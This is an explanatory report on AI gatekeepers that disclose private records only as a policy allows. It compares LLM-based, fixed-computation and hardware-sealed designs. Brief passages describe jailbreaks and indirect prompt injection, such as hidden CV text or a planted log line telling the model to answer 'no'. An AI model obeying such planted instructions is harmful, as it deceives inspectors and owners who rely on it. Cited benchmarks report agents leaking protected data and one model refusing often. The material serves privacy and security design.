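# AI gatekeepers for private data: disclosing only what a policy permits, for compliance, whistleblowing and treaty monitoring

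## What an AI gatekeeper is and the ideas it builds on

An AI gatekeeper is a software system that holds private records, keeps them up to date, and answers outsiders' questions only as far as a disclosure policy permits. The policy is a set of rules for what the system may release, to whom, and when. Proposed uses include regulators checking companies, journalists querying leaked files, and rival states verifying a treaty. The idea draws on cryptography, computer security and the philosophy of privacy, and most of it is older than the language models that have made it look practical.

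An imaginary chemical plant has a permit to discharge at most 50 kilograms of a solvent into a river on any one day. The plant's discharge log would show whether it kept to that limit. But the log also shows how much the plant produces, when it shuts down for repairs and who was on shift, and a competitor would pay for some of that information. So an AI gatekeeper holds the log. When an inspector asks whether the discharge went over 50 kilograms on any day in March, the gatekeeper answers only "yes" or "no".

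This exchange involves four roles. The owner, here the company, is the body whose records the gatekeeper holds. The operator runs the gatekeeper's software and machines. The recipient, here the inspector, asks the questions or receives the disclosures. The policy's author is the person or body who decided that an inspector may ask about the limit but not about production.

Different parties can fill these roles. The company could operate the gatekeeper on its own servers, which is convenient but gives the inspector little reason to trust the answers. A cloud provider, the environmental agency, or a neutral body that both sides pay could operate it instead. The agency could write the policy alone or negotiate it with the company. If two rival states each deposit records about their own missiles and ask questions about the other's, both are owners and recipients, and neither will want the other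 as operator. When an employee deposits leaked documents for a journalist to query, the employee writes the policy.

### Why permission to read is not enough

Ordinary access control is a list of who may open which file. For the plant, it would either let the inspector open the March log or keep the inspector out. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, explain why this choice is a poor one, starting from what they call the copy problem. Once people have received information, normally no technical barrier stops them from passing it on or using it for something else, only the threat of legal or social penalties. An inspector who may read the log to check one figure can also photograph it and show it to a future employer.

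The bundling problem makes this worse. A fact that someone needs often comes tied to facts they don't need, because the format allows nothing else or because nobody would believe the fact on its own. Trask and colleagues use the example of a driver's licence. The doorman of a bar needs to know only that a customer is old enough, but the licence also shows everything else printed on it, and a date of birth cut out of the card would get nobody in. Similarly, if the company sent the inspector only a slip of paper reading "highest day in March: 41 kilograms", the inspector would have little reason to believe it.

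Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, also describe an edit problem. If the holder of some information changes it before sending it, the recipient cannot tell. Redaction has this problem because a company allowed to black out parts of its log before handing it over could also alter the rest.

### The trusted third party

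The traditional remedy is a trusted third party that sees both sides' secrets and reports only an agreed result. An accounting firm could read the plant's whole log and write one line to the inspector. The inspector then has nothing to copy, and the company no longer prepares the extract. But the firm now knows more than the inspector would have, and somebody has to watch the firm. Trask and colleagues call this the recursive oversight problem.

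Cryptographers have worked for decades on doing without the intermediary. Their classic exercise is the millionaires' problem, in which two people want to find out who is richer without revealing what either of them has. Andrew Yao showed in 1982 how the two could compute the answer between themselves. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, propose bringing the intermediary back, with a machine learning model in the part. The two millionaires agree on four things:

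- the model;
- a prompt, which instructs it to output "first" if A's number is bigger than B's and "second" otherwise;
- a constraint on the inputs, which must be 32-bit integers;
- a constraint on the outputs, so that only those two words can leave.

Shumailov and colleagues also require the model to be stateless, meaning that it keeps nothing from one exchange to the next. An accountant would remember the plant's log after reading it, but an operator can reset a model after every question. The gatekeeper still needs some memory, because the plant adds to its log every day and a careful policy may depend on what the inspector has already asked. Its designers have to keep that memory outside the model.

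Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their proposal replaces one trusted party with another. They argue that the kind of trust is different, because people traditionally rely on an intermediary's honesty, but here they would rely on the model's design and the constraints around it. They also note that no standard yet exists for who should run such a system. One option they describe is a neutral host that all the participants accept, which would mean trusting that host to operate the system.

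### Structured transparency

The general aim behind an AI gatekeeper is to arrange an information flow so that it serves an agreed use and no other. Trask and colleagues call this structured transparency, a name they credit to Eric Drexler. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces standards, set in advance, for who may learn which facts, when, and for what purposes they may use them. The aim is old. A secret ballot gives the public the count and hides each person's vote. A bomb-sniffing dog, much like the inspector with a one-word answer, lets a guard learn that a bag is safe without learning what is in it.

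The framework divides the aim into five parts, which Trask and colleagues illustrate with a posted letter.

Input privacy means someone can process information without being able to see it, as a postal service carries a sealed envelope. At the plant, it means the operator's staff can't read the discharge log even though their machines compute on it.

Output privacy means that the recipient should not be able to work backwards from the answer to the records. In the letter, it covers whatever the writer chose to leave out. A single "no" about March reveals very little to the inspector. But if the policy let the inspector choose the threshold and the day, they could ask whether the discharge on 3 March exceeded 500 kilograms and, if not, whether it exceeded 250. Each answer halves the range, so ten answers can identify any whole number of kilograms from 0 to 1,000. Cumulative leakage is what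 a recipient can infer from many answers like these, each of which the policy permitted. Fixing the threshold at 50 kilograms prevents this particular search. For statistical results, a more general tool is differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise so that the designers can prove a bound on what the results reveal about any one record.

Input verification lets the recipient check that the information came from a source they trust, as a signature does on a letter. The plant's flow meter could cryptographically sign each reading as it is taken. Any reading changed afterwards would then fail the check, but the signature would not show whether the meter was on the right pipe.

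Output verification lets the recipient check the processing itself. In the letter example, an unbroken wax seal does this. The inspector wants to know that the "no" came from comparing all 31 daily totals with the limit, and that nobody dropped the bad days first. Auditors have usually had to look at the data to establish this, which brings back the recursive oversight problem. Trask and colleagues expect cryptography to let an auditor confirm that a test ran correctly while learning nothing beyond its result. One tool for this is the zero-knowledge proof, which lets a verifier confirm that a statement is true without seeing the data behind it.

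Flow governance concerns who can change the arrangement. It holds when everyone with a legitimate stake in the information has a guarantee that the flow will keep to its intended use. If the company could quietly raise the threshold from 50 kilograms to 80, or the agency could add a question about staffing, the other protections would achieve little. Trask and colleagues give the example of safety-deposit boxes that need several keys. The equivalent for the plant would be a policy that changes only when the company and the agency both sign.

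Privacy and verification are in tension in this scheme, since the easiest way to make an answer believable is to show the records behind it. Not every case needs all five parts. For household energy data from smart meters, Trask and colleagues judge that verification is probably unnecessary, because nobody involved gains by falsifying the readings. The plant could gain by falsifying its data, because it faces a penalty if the answer is "yes". A gatekeeper with perfect privacy and no verification would therefore be of little use to the inspector.

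### Contextual integrity

Structured transparency describes how to enforce a flow of information once people have agreed on one. Trask and colleagues deliberately leave open which flows are good. For that they refer to contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that a flow of information is right or wrong according to the norms of the setting in which it takes place. Nissenbaum (2004) introduced the idea in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public places, which older theories of privacy did not explain well. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, which criticizes the theory, describes it as a dominant theory of privacy, perhaps the dominant one, among policy-minded scholars in law and computer science.

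Nissenbaum (2019) writes in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* that judging a flow of information requires knowing five things: the sender, the recipient, the subject (whom the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the terms on which it passes). Changing any of them can make a proper flow improper. For example, Nissenbaum argues that a street camera changes the terms, even if any passer-by could see the same people, because those people can no longer see who is watching them.

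Nissenbaum's theory separates privacy from secrecy. Citizens who report their earnings to the tax authority give up no privacy under this theory, because the flow of information is appropriate. The theory concerns personal information, so it applies directly to the names on the plant's shift list and only by analogy to its production figures. A safety inspector may properly learn who was on duty the night a worker was hurt, but giving the same list to a recruiter would breach the norms under which the workers gave their names.

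A disclosure policy can be read as a list of permitted flows, each specifying Nissenbaum's five parameters. Nissenbaum prefers the word "norm" to "rule" because norms may be unwritten, approximate and known only locally. This makes it hard for a programmer to specify the parameters and turn the norms into code.

### Terms from hardware and security

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a computer isolated by hardware. Software outside it, including the operating system, cannot read or change the code and data inside. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2023) describes this as a way to protect data in use, complementing the encryption that already protects data in storage and in transit.

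Remote attestation lets a person elsewhere check which program a TEE is running. The person sends a fresh random number, and the TEE signs it together with a fingerprint of its code. This proves the identity of the code but not that the code is harmless, a distinction made in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026).

The glossary of the US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a jailbreak as an attack in which a model's own user tries to get around the restrictions on its outputs. For example, an inspector at the plant might word a question to get the model to reveal the production figures.

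In what NIST calls indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while working. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a CV with hidden text that tells a recruiter's model to approve the candidate. The company could try to deceive the inspector in the same way, by planting a line in the discharge log that tells the model to answer "no".

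### Three views on how to build the gate

Some researchers would have a language model read the request, the records and the policy, then decide what to disclose. Gooen (2024) named this design in *LLM-Secured Systems*. Others would have the parties agree in advance on exactly which computation may run on the records, and would prove a mathematical limit on what its result reveals. A third group, including Duddu and He (2026) in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, would let a language model read the records only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), with a monitor on its output and attestations of what it did.

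These views differ on whether the gatekeeper can be manipulated, why the recipient should believe its answers, and who controls the policy. A program that compares 31 numbers with 50 has no prompt for anyone to subvert, but it also can't answer a question that nobody foresaw, such as whether the plant's managers knew about a leak. The recipient's reason to believe an answer may be a mathematical proof, a hardware maker's signature, or a model's record of good behaviour in tests. Whoever writes a language model's instructions can change the policy with one sentence, whereas a new fixed computation needs the agreement of everyone who has to take part in it. Sealing the model in hardware doesn't make the instructions harder to rewrite, but the recipient can detect the change if the attestation covers them.

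## The case for letting a language model decide what to disclose

Gooen published the post that named LLM-secured systems on 18 June 2024, after about a week's work. Most of its ideas had existed for years across many sources. Gooen wanted to give them a common structure and list their uses, which range from arms control to checking whether two people are attracted to each other.

The post starts from a thought experiment in which Dropbox, the cloud-storage company, sells a premium service that assigns each customer a private lawyer. Instead of deciding folder by folder who may open what, the customer explains their preferences and the lawyer handles every request. A cousin who asks for photos gets the ones the customer would be comfortable sharing. A possible employer gets a summary of the customer's job history without the sensitive parts. If a legal dispute depends on whether the customer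 was in Hawaii on a certain date, the lawyer finds the minimum evidence that would prove it. If scientists offer money for data about the customer's illness, the lawyer checks their claims, makes sure they will dispose of the data afterwards, and asks the customer before sending anything. After each disclosure, the customer gets an email listing what went to whom and why.

An access-control list would fail at most of this because its rules are written in advance, and nobody would think to write one about Hawaii. The lawyer can handle unforeseen requests by applying a rough understanding of what the customer wants.

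Few people could afford the lawyer, so Gooen replaces the lawyer with a language model, which would be far cheaper and faster. Gooen also claims three other advantages. An operator can record everything the model does to check for leaks, which is impossible with a lawyer. Lawyers differ, but every customer can have a copy of the same model, so testing one copy gives some evidence about the others. An operator can also erase the model's memory of a file, which nobody can do to a lawyer. However, a complete record of the model's work is itself a sensitive file, and every copy shares the same flaws. Erasable memory is new, and much of the later work builds on it.

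### The design

In this system, a data repository holds the owner's records, and only the model can read it. The model's goal could in principle be a mathematical function to maximize, but Gooen expects it to be a prompt, together with fine-tuning, which is further training on examples. A client, which this report calls the recipient, asks for information, and a log records every exchange.

The model's goal depends on who sets the system up. If the data's owner does, the model represents the owner's interests, as a private lawyer would. If a third party installs it to monitor the owner, the model has to balance the owner's privacy against revealing key information. The lawyer analogy doesn't fit that case well, since an inspector at a chemical plant, for example, would want something closer to a referee.

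Gooen divides the model's work into five functions, including querying and verifying claims. Querying means answering broad questions about mixed records. In 2024 no program could tell its user how often they had discussed Mexican food with relatives across emails, Facebook notifications and text messages, and a gatekeeper would have to answer such questions with no human checking. To rely on the model to verify claims, the recipient has to trust the records, the model's reliability, and whoever instructed the model to tell the truth.

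The model's central function is deciding what to share. It could follow a simple policy, such as sending out a filtered summary every day. It could also guess the owner's preferences from examples, or do an explicit cost-benefit analysis. The remaining functions are sharing particular records with particular people and negotiating. The first would be useful even without the other functions. In negotiating, the model asks a recipient for clarification or proof before it releases anything.

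The post also describes how someone could build a basic version that same week:

1. Set up a secure server and install Llama 3, a model from Meta that anyone can download.
2. Load it with photos, emails and other documents, but leave out passwords and financial data. Index the documents so that the model can retrieve the relevant ones for each question.
3. Build a chat page where contacts log in through Facebook or Google.
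4. Optionally, write many examples of how to answer different people, and fine-tune the model on them.
5. Pass each request to the model, which judges whether the owner would be comfortable with sharing the data.
6. Save every exchange.
7. Let the model search that log before it answers, and add limits based on it to the prompt, such as at most three short conversations a day with most people.

### One request from question to reply

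Suppose the company that owns the chemical plant has built such a system, and an inspector asks whether any manager knew about a solvent leak before 12 March, a question nobody wrote a program to answer.

The login page identifies the inspector. The model searches the log, finds one earlier conversation with this inspector that day, and continues because the limit is three. It then searches the repository and retrieves some maintenance reports and a dozen emails. In one email, dated 9 March, a shift supervisor tells a manager that a valve on the solvent line "is dripping again". A keyword search for "leak" would have missed this email. Finally, the model checks its goal, which permits it to disclose facts about compliance but not names or production figures.

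The model can now tell the inspector that one manager knew by 9 March. If the inspector had asked for the whole email thread, the model would have refused. If neither the prompt nor the examples settle whether to disclose something, the model emails the owner and waits for a decision. The log records the outcome in each case.

The model used judgement to decide which emails were relevant, whether a dripping valve counts as a leak, whether the policy allows the answer, and how much to say. A fixed program could not make any of these judgements, but the model could get any of them wrong.

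A gatekeeper that is unsure whether to disclose something can ask the owner, which works well for family photos. At the plant, this would let the company block evidence against itself, so a gatekeeper that a regulator relies on would have to send doubtful cases to someone other than the company.

### When both sides have a gatekeeper

A careful gatekeeper will ask why someone is requesting data, and answering its questions could be a lot of work for the recipient. Gooen suggests that recipients use their own gatekeepers, which hold records about them and can vouch for their intentions. The plant's gatekeeper could ask the inspectorate's whether an investigation is open and which facts it needs. If one side didn't trust the other, a third gatekeeper could vouch for the side in doubt.

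Gooen imagines someone asking their own model how people enjoy working at Microsoft, and the gatekeepers of many employees then negotiating over what to contribute. Gooen also suggests that company staff who must not tip off financial traders could be limited to communicating with them through gatekeepers that a third party monitors.

When both sides have secrets, either can leak them, and a conversation creates more chances for leaks than a single answer. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) measured this with pairs of agents, models that act on somebody's behalf. Each agent held its own user's profile, with 147 personal attributes on average, and the pair had a task such as negotiating with a landlord. Going from one turn of conversation to six raised leakage by up to three times. The more useful agents also leaked more. Averaged over different prompts and partners, one small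 Qwen model shared 46% of what the task required and 4.7% of what it should have withheld, compared with 25% and 0.8% for a small Llama model. All the models were open-weight and of modest size, so these percentages are weak evidence about the best current systems.

Sharma and colleagues suspect that usefulness and leakage are structurally linked in current systems. In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found evidence that training can weaken the link. They first noticed that GPT-5.5 had disclosed a user's budget and lease constraints during a rental negotiation. They then trained small models, much weaker than GPT-5.5, against an opponent model that tried to reconstruct the user's private facts from each reply. The reward was *U* − 0.5*L*, where *U* measures progress on the task and *L* is the share of exploitable facts that the opponent could recover, weighted by severity.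 In single exchanges, this cut the leakage of their 8-billion-parameter models by 31 to 44 percentage points without making them less useful. But the opponent stayed fixed throughout training, and a real counterparty would adapt.

A gatekeeper can also reveal private information through its behavior. For example, a negotiator who concedes quickly and then stops has shown roughly where their limit is. Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, added calibrated randomness to an agent's offers. In 3,000 simulated negotiations, this reduced an adversary's accuracy at inferring the private limits by 43–50%, while the deal success rate stayed above 90%.

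### A trusted third party for questions that cryptography can't handle

In January 2025 Shumailov and colleagues reached a similar design by starting from cryptography. Several parties hold private data *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ and want to learn *y* = *F*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) for an agreed function *F*. The result should be correct, and nobody should learn anything else about anyone's data. Secure multi-party computation does this without an intermediary if someone can write *F* as a circuit of simple logical operations.

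Some questions are easy to write as a circuit. Two companies may want to know how many age groups they both target. Each writes its list as a string of ones and zeros, and the circuit compares the strings position by position and adds up the matches. Larger circuits take more computation, so finer age groups and more attributes add to the work. Nobody knows how to draw a circuit for a question like whether a plant's managers knew about a leak, but a language model needs only a prompt in ordinary language.

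In one of their examples, a regulator wants to check that a business keeps its data protection promises, such as not storing unencrypted passwords, but the business doesn't want to reveal its trade secrets. As with the two millionaires, the parties agree in advance on the model, the prompt and the permitted outputs, which here are "YES" and "NO". The model can read the code and the database but can't change either. If the answer is "YES", both sides learn this. In another example, research groups submit lists of their current projects and learn only whether they are competing.

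Shumailov and colleagues set three requirements for what they call a trusted capable model environment. The model must be trustworthy and good enough at the task. It must be stateless. The system must also explicitly control what flows in and out, in a way that lets users verify that the agreed model, prompt and constraints are in place. As an ideal case, they imagine a model built into a chip. The parties X-ray the chip to compare it with the blueprints, put it inside a metal cage that blocks radio signals, and cut the power to wipe its memory. The model can output only a number from 1 to 10.

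The output constraint provides much of the protection. A model that can output only "YES" or "NO" reveals at most one bit per question, apart from anything leaked through side channels such as its response time. This limit holds however badly the model behaves, even if someone has tampered with it. But the constraint doesn't ensure that the answer is correct, and it removes some of the flexibility that made the lawyer attractive, since the model can no longer give an answer such as "one manager knew by 9 March".

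Users depend on the model's ability for correct answers. Shumailov and colleagues concede that their guarantees are heuristic and weaker than cryptographic ones, and that this is partly unavoidable because a question in ordinary language may not correspond to any precise function *F*. They also tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, on a classic puzzle from cryptography. They gave it a thousand random graphs whose points had been coloured with three colours, and asked whether any two connected points shared a colour. It was right only 35% of the time. When it approved a colouring it was usually correct (83%), but it recognized only 14% of the valid ones. A compliance checker that detected violations with the same error rates would raise few false alarms but miss six violations out of seven.

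The same model succeeded more often at writing code that checks a colouring. So a gatekeeper could leave well-defined questions to ordinary programs, perhaps written by the model, and use the model's judgement for the rest. In 2026 Duddu and He built a working implementation of the general idea.

### A stateless model with growing records

Shumailov and colleagues want the model to be stateless so that nobody can extract private data from it later, and so that it can't treat a user differently because of earlier exchanges. But the last step of Gooen's build requires the model to keep state, since it checks its history with a person before telling them anything.

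A gatekeeper needs a history of past exchanges to guard against cumulative leakage, but that history might lead it to answer an inspector less fully because of a complaint the inspector made last year.

The conflict mostly goes away if the memory is stored outside the model. For each question, software fetches the relevant entries from an ordinary database, passes them to the model, and wipes them afterwards. The history then becomes one more input that the parties can agree on in advance. They could decide, for instance, that the model receives an inspector's past questions but not past complaints. Some limits, such as three conversations a day, can be enforced by a few lines of code without a model.

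Continuous updating still causes problems. Parties who approved a model and a prompt in January have not approved the emails that arrive in June, and no input constraint on emails can be as tight as "32-bit integers". Somebody also has to classify each new record before anyone asks about it. To handle this, *EP-Mem* (2026), a design for the memory of personal assistants, gives each of the user's contacts a privacy level and each category of information one or more levels at which the assistant may disclose it. Facts that match no category go to a level that only the user can see. That default is sensible for a personal assistant, but at the plant it would reward the company for writing emails that are hard to classify.

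Fine-tuning is the other weak point. If the training examples contain real records, some of their content can end up in the model's weights (the numbers set during training), and resetting the model between questions doesn't remove it. A designer who wants a stateless model would have to fine-tune on invented examples or put the examples in the prompt instead.

### Inspecting information and then forgetting it

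The economic case for a gatekeeper starts from a paradox that Kenneth Arrow described. Buyers can't tell what information is worth until they have seen it, and once they have seen it they have no reason to pay. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) gives the example of an American spy in the Soviet Union who wants to sell the KGB a list of the other spies' names. The KGB won't buy the list without verifying it, and it won't pay for names it has already read. A software agent can avoid this problem because, unlike a person, it can read the list, decide whether to buy it, and erase all memory of it if there is no sale.

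Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*, tested whether this helps in a simulated market for passages from 725 research papers on language models. A buyer's agent received a question and a budget, and posted a request. Vendors' agents replied with the full text of passages and their prices. The buyer's agent read the passages and chose which to buy, and the system erased the rest from the agent's memory. In the comparison condition, the agent saw only the paper and section titles.

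Each question had one passage that was known to answer it. When the agents could inspect the text, GPT-4 bought that passage and nothing else 17% more often, Llama 2 18% more often, and GPT-3.5 only 5% more often. GPT-4 also rated the final answers higher for the same spending when agents could inspect the text. Without inspection, answer quality stopped improving once an agent had spent about 50 dollars of play money. GPT-3.5 would buy two paraphrases of the same passage unless its prompt told it to stage a debate between someone who wanted the best information and someone who wanted to save money.

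Forgetting was assumed in this experiment, because the market's own software controlled the buyers' agents. The results show that inspection is valuable, but not how a seller could be sure that a real buyer had kept no copy.

In *NDAI Agreements*, Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) set out to fill that gap. The name plays on NDA, short for non-disclosure agreement. In their model, an inventor needs an investor's money but fears that the investor will steal the idea. Suppose the invention is worth 100 with the investment, and the inventor could get 40 from it without the investor. Without protection, the investor can take whatever the inventor reveals, so the inventor reveals nothing and gets 40, and the investor gets nothing.

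Now each of them sends an agent into a trusted execution environment (TEE). The inventor's agent reveals the invention, the investor's agent evaluates it, and they bargain. If they agree, the system releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor. If either agent walks away, the system deletes everything. Cooperation adds 60 to what the inventor could earn alone, and under the standard bargaining solution they split this evenly, so the investor pays 70 and keeps 30. In general, if the inventor alone could realize a fraction α of the value, the inventor's share is (1 + α)/2. The main theorem is that the inventor then discloses everything and both sides do better than before.

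The theorem assumes that agents faithfully pursue their owners' interests and that the invention isn't too valuable for the hardware to protect. The limit on its value depends on how likely a breach is to be detected and how heavy the penalty would be. If the invention is worth more than this limit, the inventor reveals only part of it. Stephenson and colleagues also consider agents that make mistakes about the price. A cap on the buyer's budget and a minimum price for the seller contain most of the damage, but the researchers concede that the gains could shrink considerably if agents make bigger mistakes about more complex inventions.

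They also explain why a cryptographic proof of selected facts often isn't enough. Someone who can't see the goods doesn't know which properties to ask about. A buyer who wants a forklift might ask for proof that the goods can lift 10,000 pounds and use very little petrol, and end up paying for an elephant, which meets both conditions. This is perhaps the best argument for a model that reads everything, and it applies beyond inventions. An inspector who has to choose every question in advance may choose the wrong ones, while an agent that has seen the plant's records can work out what to ask. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) extends the idea by letting the buyer's agent inspect further information that would help it judge an offer. The agent can evaluate that information in the same way, to any chosen depth.

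Real agents don't yet behave as the theorem requires. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten models play an inventor's agent answering a buyer's questions. They told the agent in its prompt either that it was in a TEE or that it wasn't, and in some runs they let it request an attestation that the TEE was genuine. A judge model scored how much each agent disclosed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything.

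| What the agent learned about its surroundings | Average disclosure |
| --- | --- |
| No TEE | 0.30 |
| TEE, on the prompt's word alone | 0.45 |
| TEE, and the attestation passed | 0.47 |
| TEE, but the attestation failed | 0.09 |

A failed check made every model more guarded. But after a passed check, the models disclosed on average almost no more than they did after the prompt's assertion alone, and three of the ten disclosed less. The experiment used no actual TEE, so it measures only how the models respond to what they read. In an earlier trial with the board game Diplomacy, the models formed fewer and weaker alliances when they could negotiate securely, although Bottazzi and Park had expected secure negotiation to help.

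### How reliable the models are

Gooen wrote in 2024 that the models of the time failed too often, and were too opaque, for sensitive data in most applications. He recommended starting where mistakes do little harm, or having the model assist a human, for example by filtering documents for an auditor who already has permission to see them. He also suggested putting strict rules around the model, such as a maximum of 20 lines of output per person per day, or adding it to an existing permission system in which it can only restrict access further.

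Since then the querying problem has largely been solved. In *AgentCIScope*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 12 agents on 936 office tasks involving email, documents, calendars and similar applications. Every agent completed at least 93% of the tasks, so the question about Mexican food should no longer be much of an obstacle.

Agents' discretion has not kept up. In the same tests, they sent protected information to someone who shouldn't have it in 32.5% of tasks at best (Claude Opus 5, running in Anthropic's Claude Code) and 94.4% at worst (Gemini 3.8 Flash). Repeating each task five times raised the share by another 4 to 19 percentage points. On average, the agents leaked 17% of the credit-card details they should have protected and 85% of the personal preferences. They seem to recognize information that would look secret in any context, but to do much worse when the context makes it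 private, which is the judgment the lawyer was needed for.

These figures overstate the problem for a gatekeeper, because Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked and didn't show the agents the disclosure rules. *Capable but Careless* (2026) reports lower rates for some models. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 13.7% of cases while refusing only 1.7% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 also leaked comparatively little, but mainly because it refused so often, and an inspector can't use a gatekeeper that refuses everything. Across the study's 15 agents, skill at the tasks was a poor predictor of how little an agent leaked. None of these tests involved a recipient trying to trick the model.

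*Personalized Privacy Control in LLMs via Attention Head Intervention* (2026) tested policies such as "disclose health information" or "disclose only the user's name", and found that putting the policy in the prompt often failed to change what a model disclosed. This matters for Gooen's design, which sets the model's goal mostly through a prompt.

The optional fine-tuning step looks more promising. For *PrivacyAlign* (2026), 599 people marked what an agent's reply should have left out and what it should have included. Small models trained using these judgements became substantially better at protecting sensitive information without dropping what the user needed. But such training teaches a model what people in general find appropriate, and a company and its regulator may have agreed on something quite different.

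Given error rates like these, Gooen's suggestion of a model that can only add restrictions to existing permissions is the easiest to defend. At worst, a mistake by the model would release something those permissions already allow.

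## The case for fixed computations with provable limits

If a language model leaks in a few per cent of cases, nobody can predict which ones. Instead of letting the model decide what to disclose, the parties can list in advance the computations that may run on the records, and choose only ones whose results provably reveal no more than a stated amount. At the chemical plant, one such computation compares 31 daily totals with 50 and outputs one word. Rephrasing the request does not change the result. Arms-control engineers use the same idea in devices that measure a warhead and display only pass or fail.

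Cryptographers know how to keep records hidden while a computation runs, but the results can still reveal them. That risk is the stronger argument for fixing the computation in advance.

### Computing on records that stay hidden

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a result from their combined data while each sees only its own. Suppose three plants on the same river discharged 20, 35 and 15 kilograms of solvent yesterday, and they want to know the total without telling one another their figures. Each plant splits its figure into three random-looking numbers, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. The first plant might split 20 into 412, 873 and 735, which add up to 2,020, but the plants have agreed to ignore the thousands. Each plant then adds up the three numbers it holds and announces the sum. The three announced sums add up to 70, again ignoring the thousands.

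Each plant learns only the total. If two of the plants share their figures with each other, they can subtract them from 70 to get the third. No cryptography can prevent this, because it follows from the agreed total. The method also doesn't stop a plant from entering a false figure.

In homomorphic encryption, as Duddu and He describe it, one party encrypts its data, another computes on the encrypted data without being able to read it, and only the first can decrypt the result. An inspector with a tip-off about one day could use this to check the company's total for that day without revealing which day it is. If there are three possible days and the tip-off is about the second, the inspector encrypts the numbers 0, 1 and 0 and sends them to the company. The company multiplies them by its totals for the three days, say 41, 38 and 47, adds up the results, and returns the sum, which it can't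 read. The inspector decrypts it and gets 38, the total for the second day.

But a dishonest inspector could encrypt 1, 1,000 and 1,000,000 instead. The result would decrypt to 47,038,041, which contains all three totals. The company needs to know that exactly one of the encrypted numbers is 1 and the rest are 0, without learning which one is the 1.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice proves to a lender that her credit score is over 700 according to her bank's website. The lender doesn't see the rest of the credit report, such as Alice's past addresses.

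The three-colouring puzzle on which Gemini 1.5 Flash did badly shows how such a proof can work. The prover claims to know a way of colouring a graph's points so that no line joins two points of the same colour. In each round, the prover swaps the three colours at random and covers every point. The verifier picks a line at random, and the prover uncovers its two ends. If the colouring is valid, the verifier sees two different colours in a random order and learns nothing about the colouring as a whole. If the prover has no valid colouring, at least one line joins two points that break the rule. In a graph with 100 lines, each round then has at least a 1% chance of exposing the lie, and the chance of surviving 1,000 rounds is at most about 1 in 23,000.

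Cryptographers can turn a claim about any ordinary computation into a puzzle of this kind, though modern systems use faster methods. The plant's company could prove that it holds 31 readings signed by the flow meter and that none is over 50. Whoever makes the proof has to see the readings, so this method suits a gatekeeper that the company runs itself. Multi-party computation and homomorphic encryption suit cases where the operator shouldn't see the records. Bluemke and colleagues note that homomorphic encryption needs heavy computation even for fairly simple tasks, while multi-party computation needs less but requires more messages between the parties.

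They also point out that multi-party computation can protect the policy. If the company and the environmental agency each hold a share of the log that is meaningless without the other share, neither can run a new computation alone.

Bluemke and colleagues focus mainly on AI governance, where the secret is often the AI model itself. Outside researchers could run agreed tests on a company's model without getting a copy of it, and check that they were testing the right version and that nobody had altered their test code. For especially sensitive models, several bodies might each have to approve the research. An early project of this sort, the Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes, brought together Twitter, Microsoft and the governments of the United States, France and New Zealand. It planned to use PySyft, an open-source library, to let civil society researchers audit the two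 companies' recommender systems.

Bluemke and colleagues also suggest that the maker of a therapy app could monitor the quality of its model's replies without reading anyone's conversations, and that users could confirm that a deployed model is the one the auditors approved. Developers have since made progress on the proofs that this last use requires.

### How permitted answers add up

All these methods promise that nobody learns more than the result. Over many questions, the results can be enough.

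Suppose a mining company has 1,024 exploration sites and has found lithium at one of them. Its gatekeeper won't name the site but will truthfully answer general questions about it, such as whether it is in the northern half of the territory or has road access. As in the search for the discharge on 3 March, each answer can halve the possibilities, and ten are enough to identify the site because 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

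The questions don't have to build on one another. Someone could number the sites from 0 to 1,023, write each number as ten binary digits, and ask for the digits in any order. Ten people could each ask for one digit and pool the answers. A limit of three conversations a day per person, like the one in Gooen's design, wouldn't stop them. Even a gatekeeper with a complete log would have to work out that the ten people were cooperating.

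Totals cause a similar problem. Suppose the chemical plant's policy allows totals for groups of at least 20 people but nothing about individuals. On Friday, somebody asks how many sick days the current staff took last year, and the gatekeeper adds up the records of 40 workers and answers 212. One worker leaves over the weekend, and on Monday the answer to the same question is 181. Both totals comply with the policy, but anyone who subtracts one from the other can learn that the worker who left took 31 sick days.

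A gatekeeper that keeps its records up to date is especially exposed to this, since a recipient can compare its answers from before and after each update. Refusing to answer on Monday would itself be a hint. The gatekeeper also can't check its answers against everything the recipient knows from elsewhere. If the company's newsletter had already printed the Friday total, the Monday answer would be enough to reveal what had changed.

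### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a limit on what answers can reveal that holds whatever else the recipient knows. Let *M* be a procedure that takes a dataset and produces an answer with some randomness in it. *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one person's data, and any set *S* of possible answers,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*].

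One person's data can't make any answer much more likely, and ε (epsilon) sets the limit. With ε = 0.1, the data can multiply the probability of any answer by at most e^ε, or about 1.105, an increase of about 10.5%.

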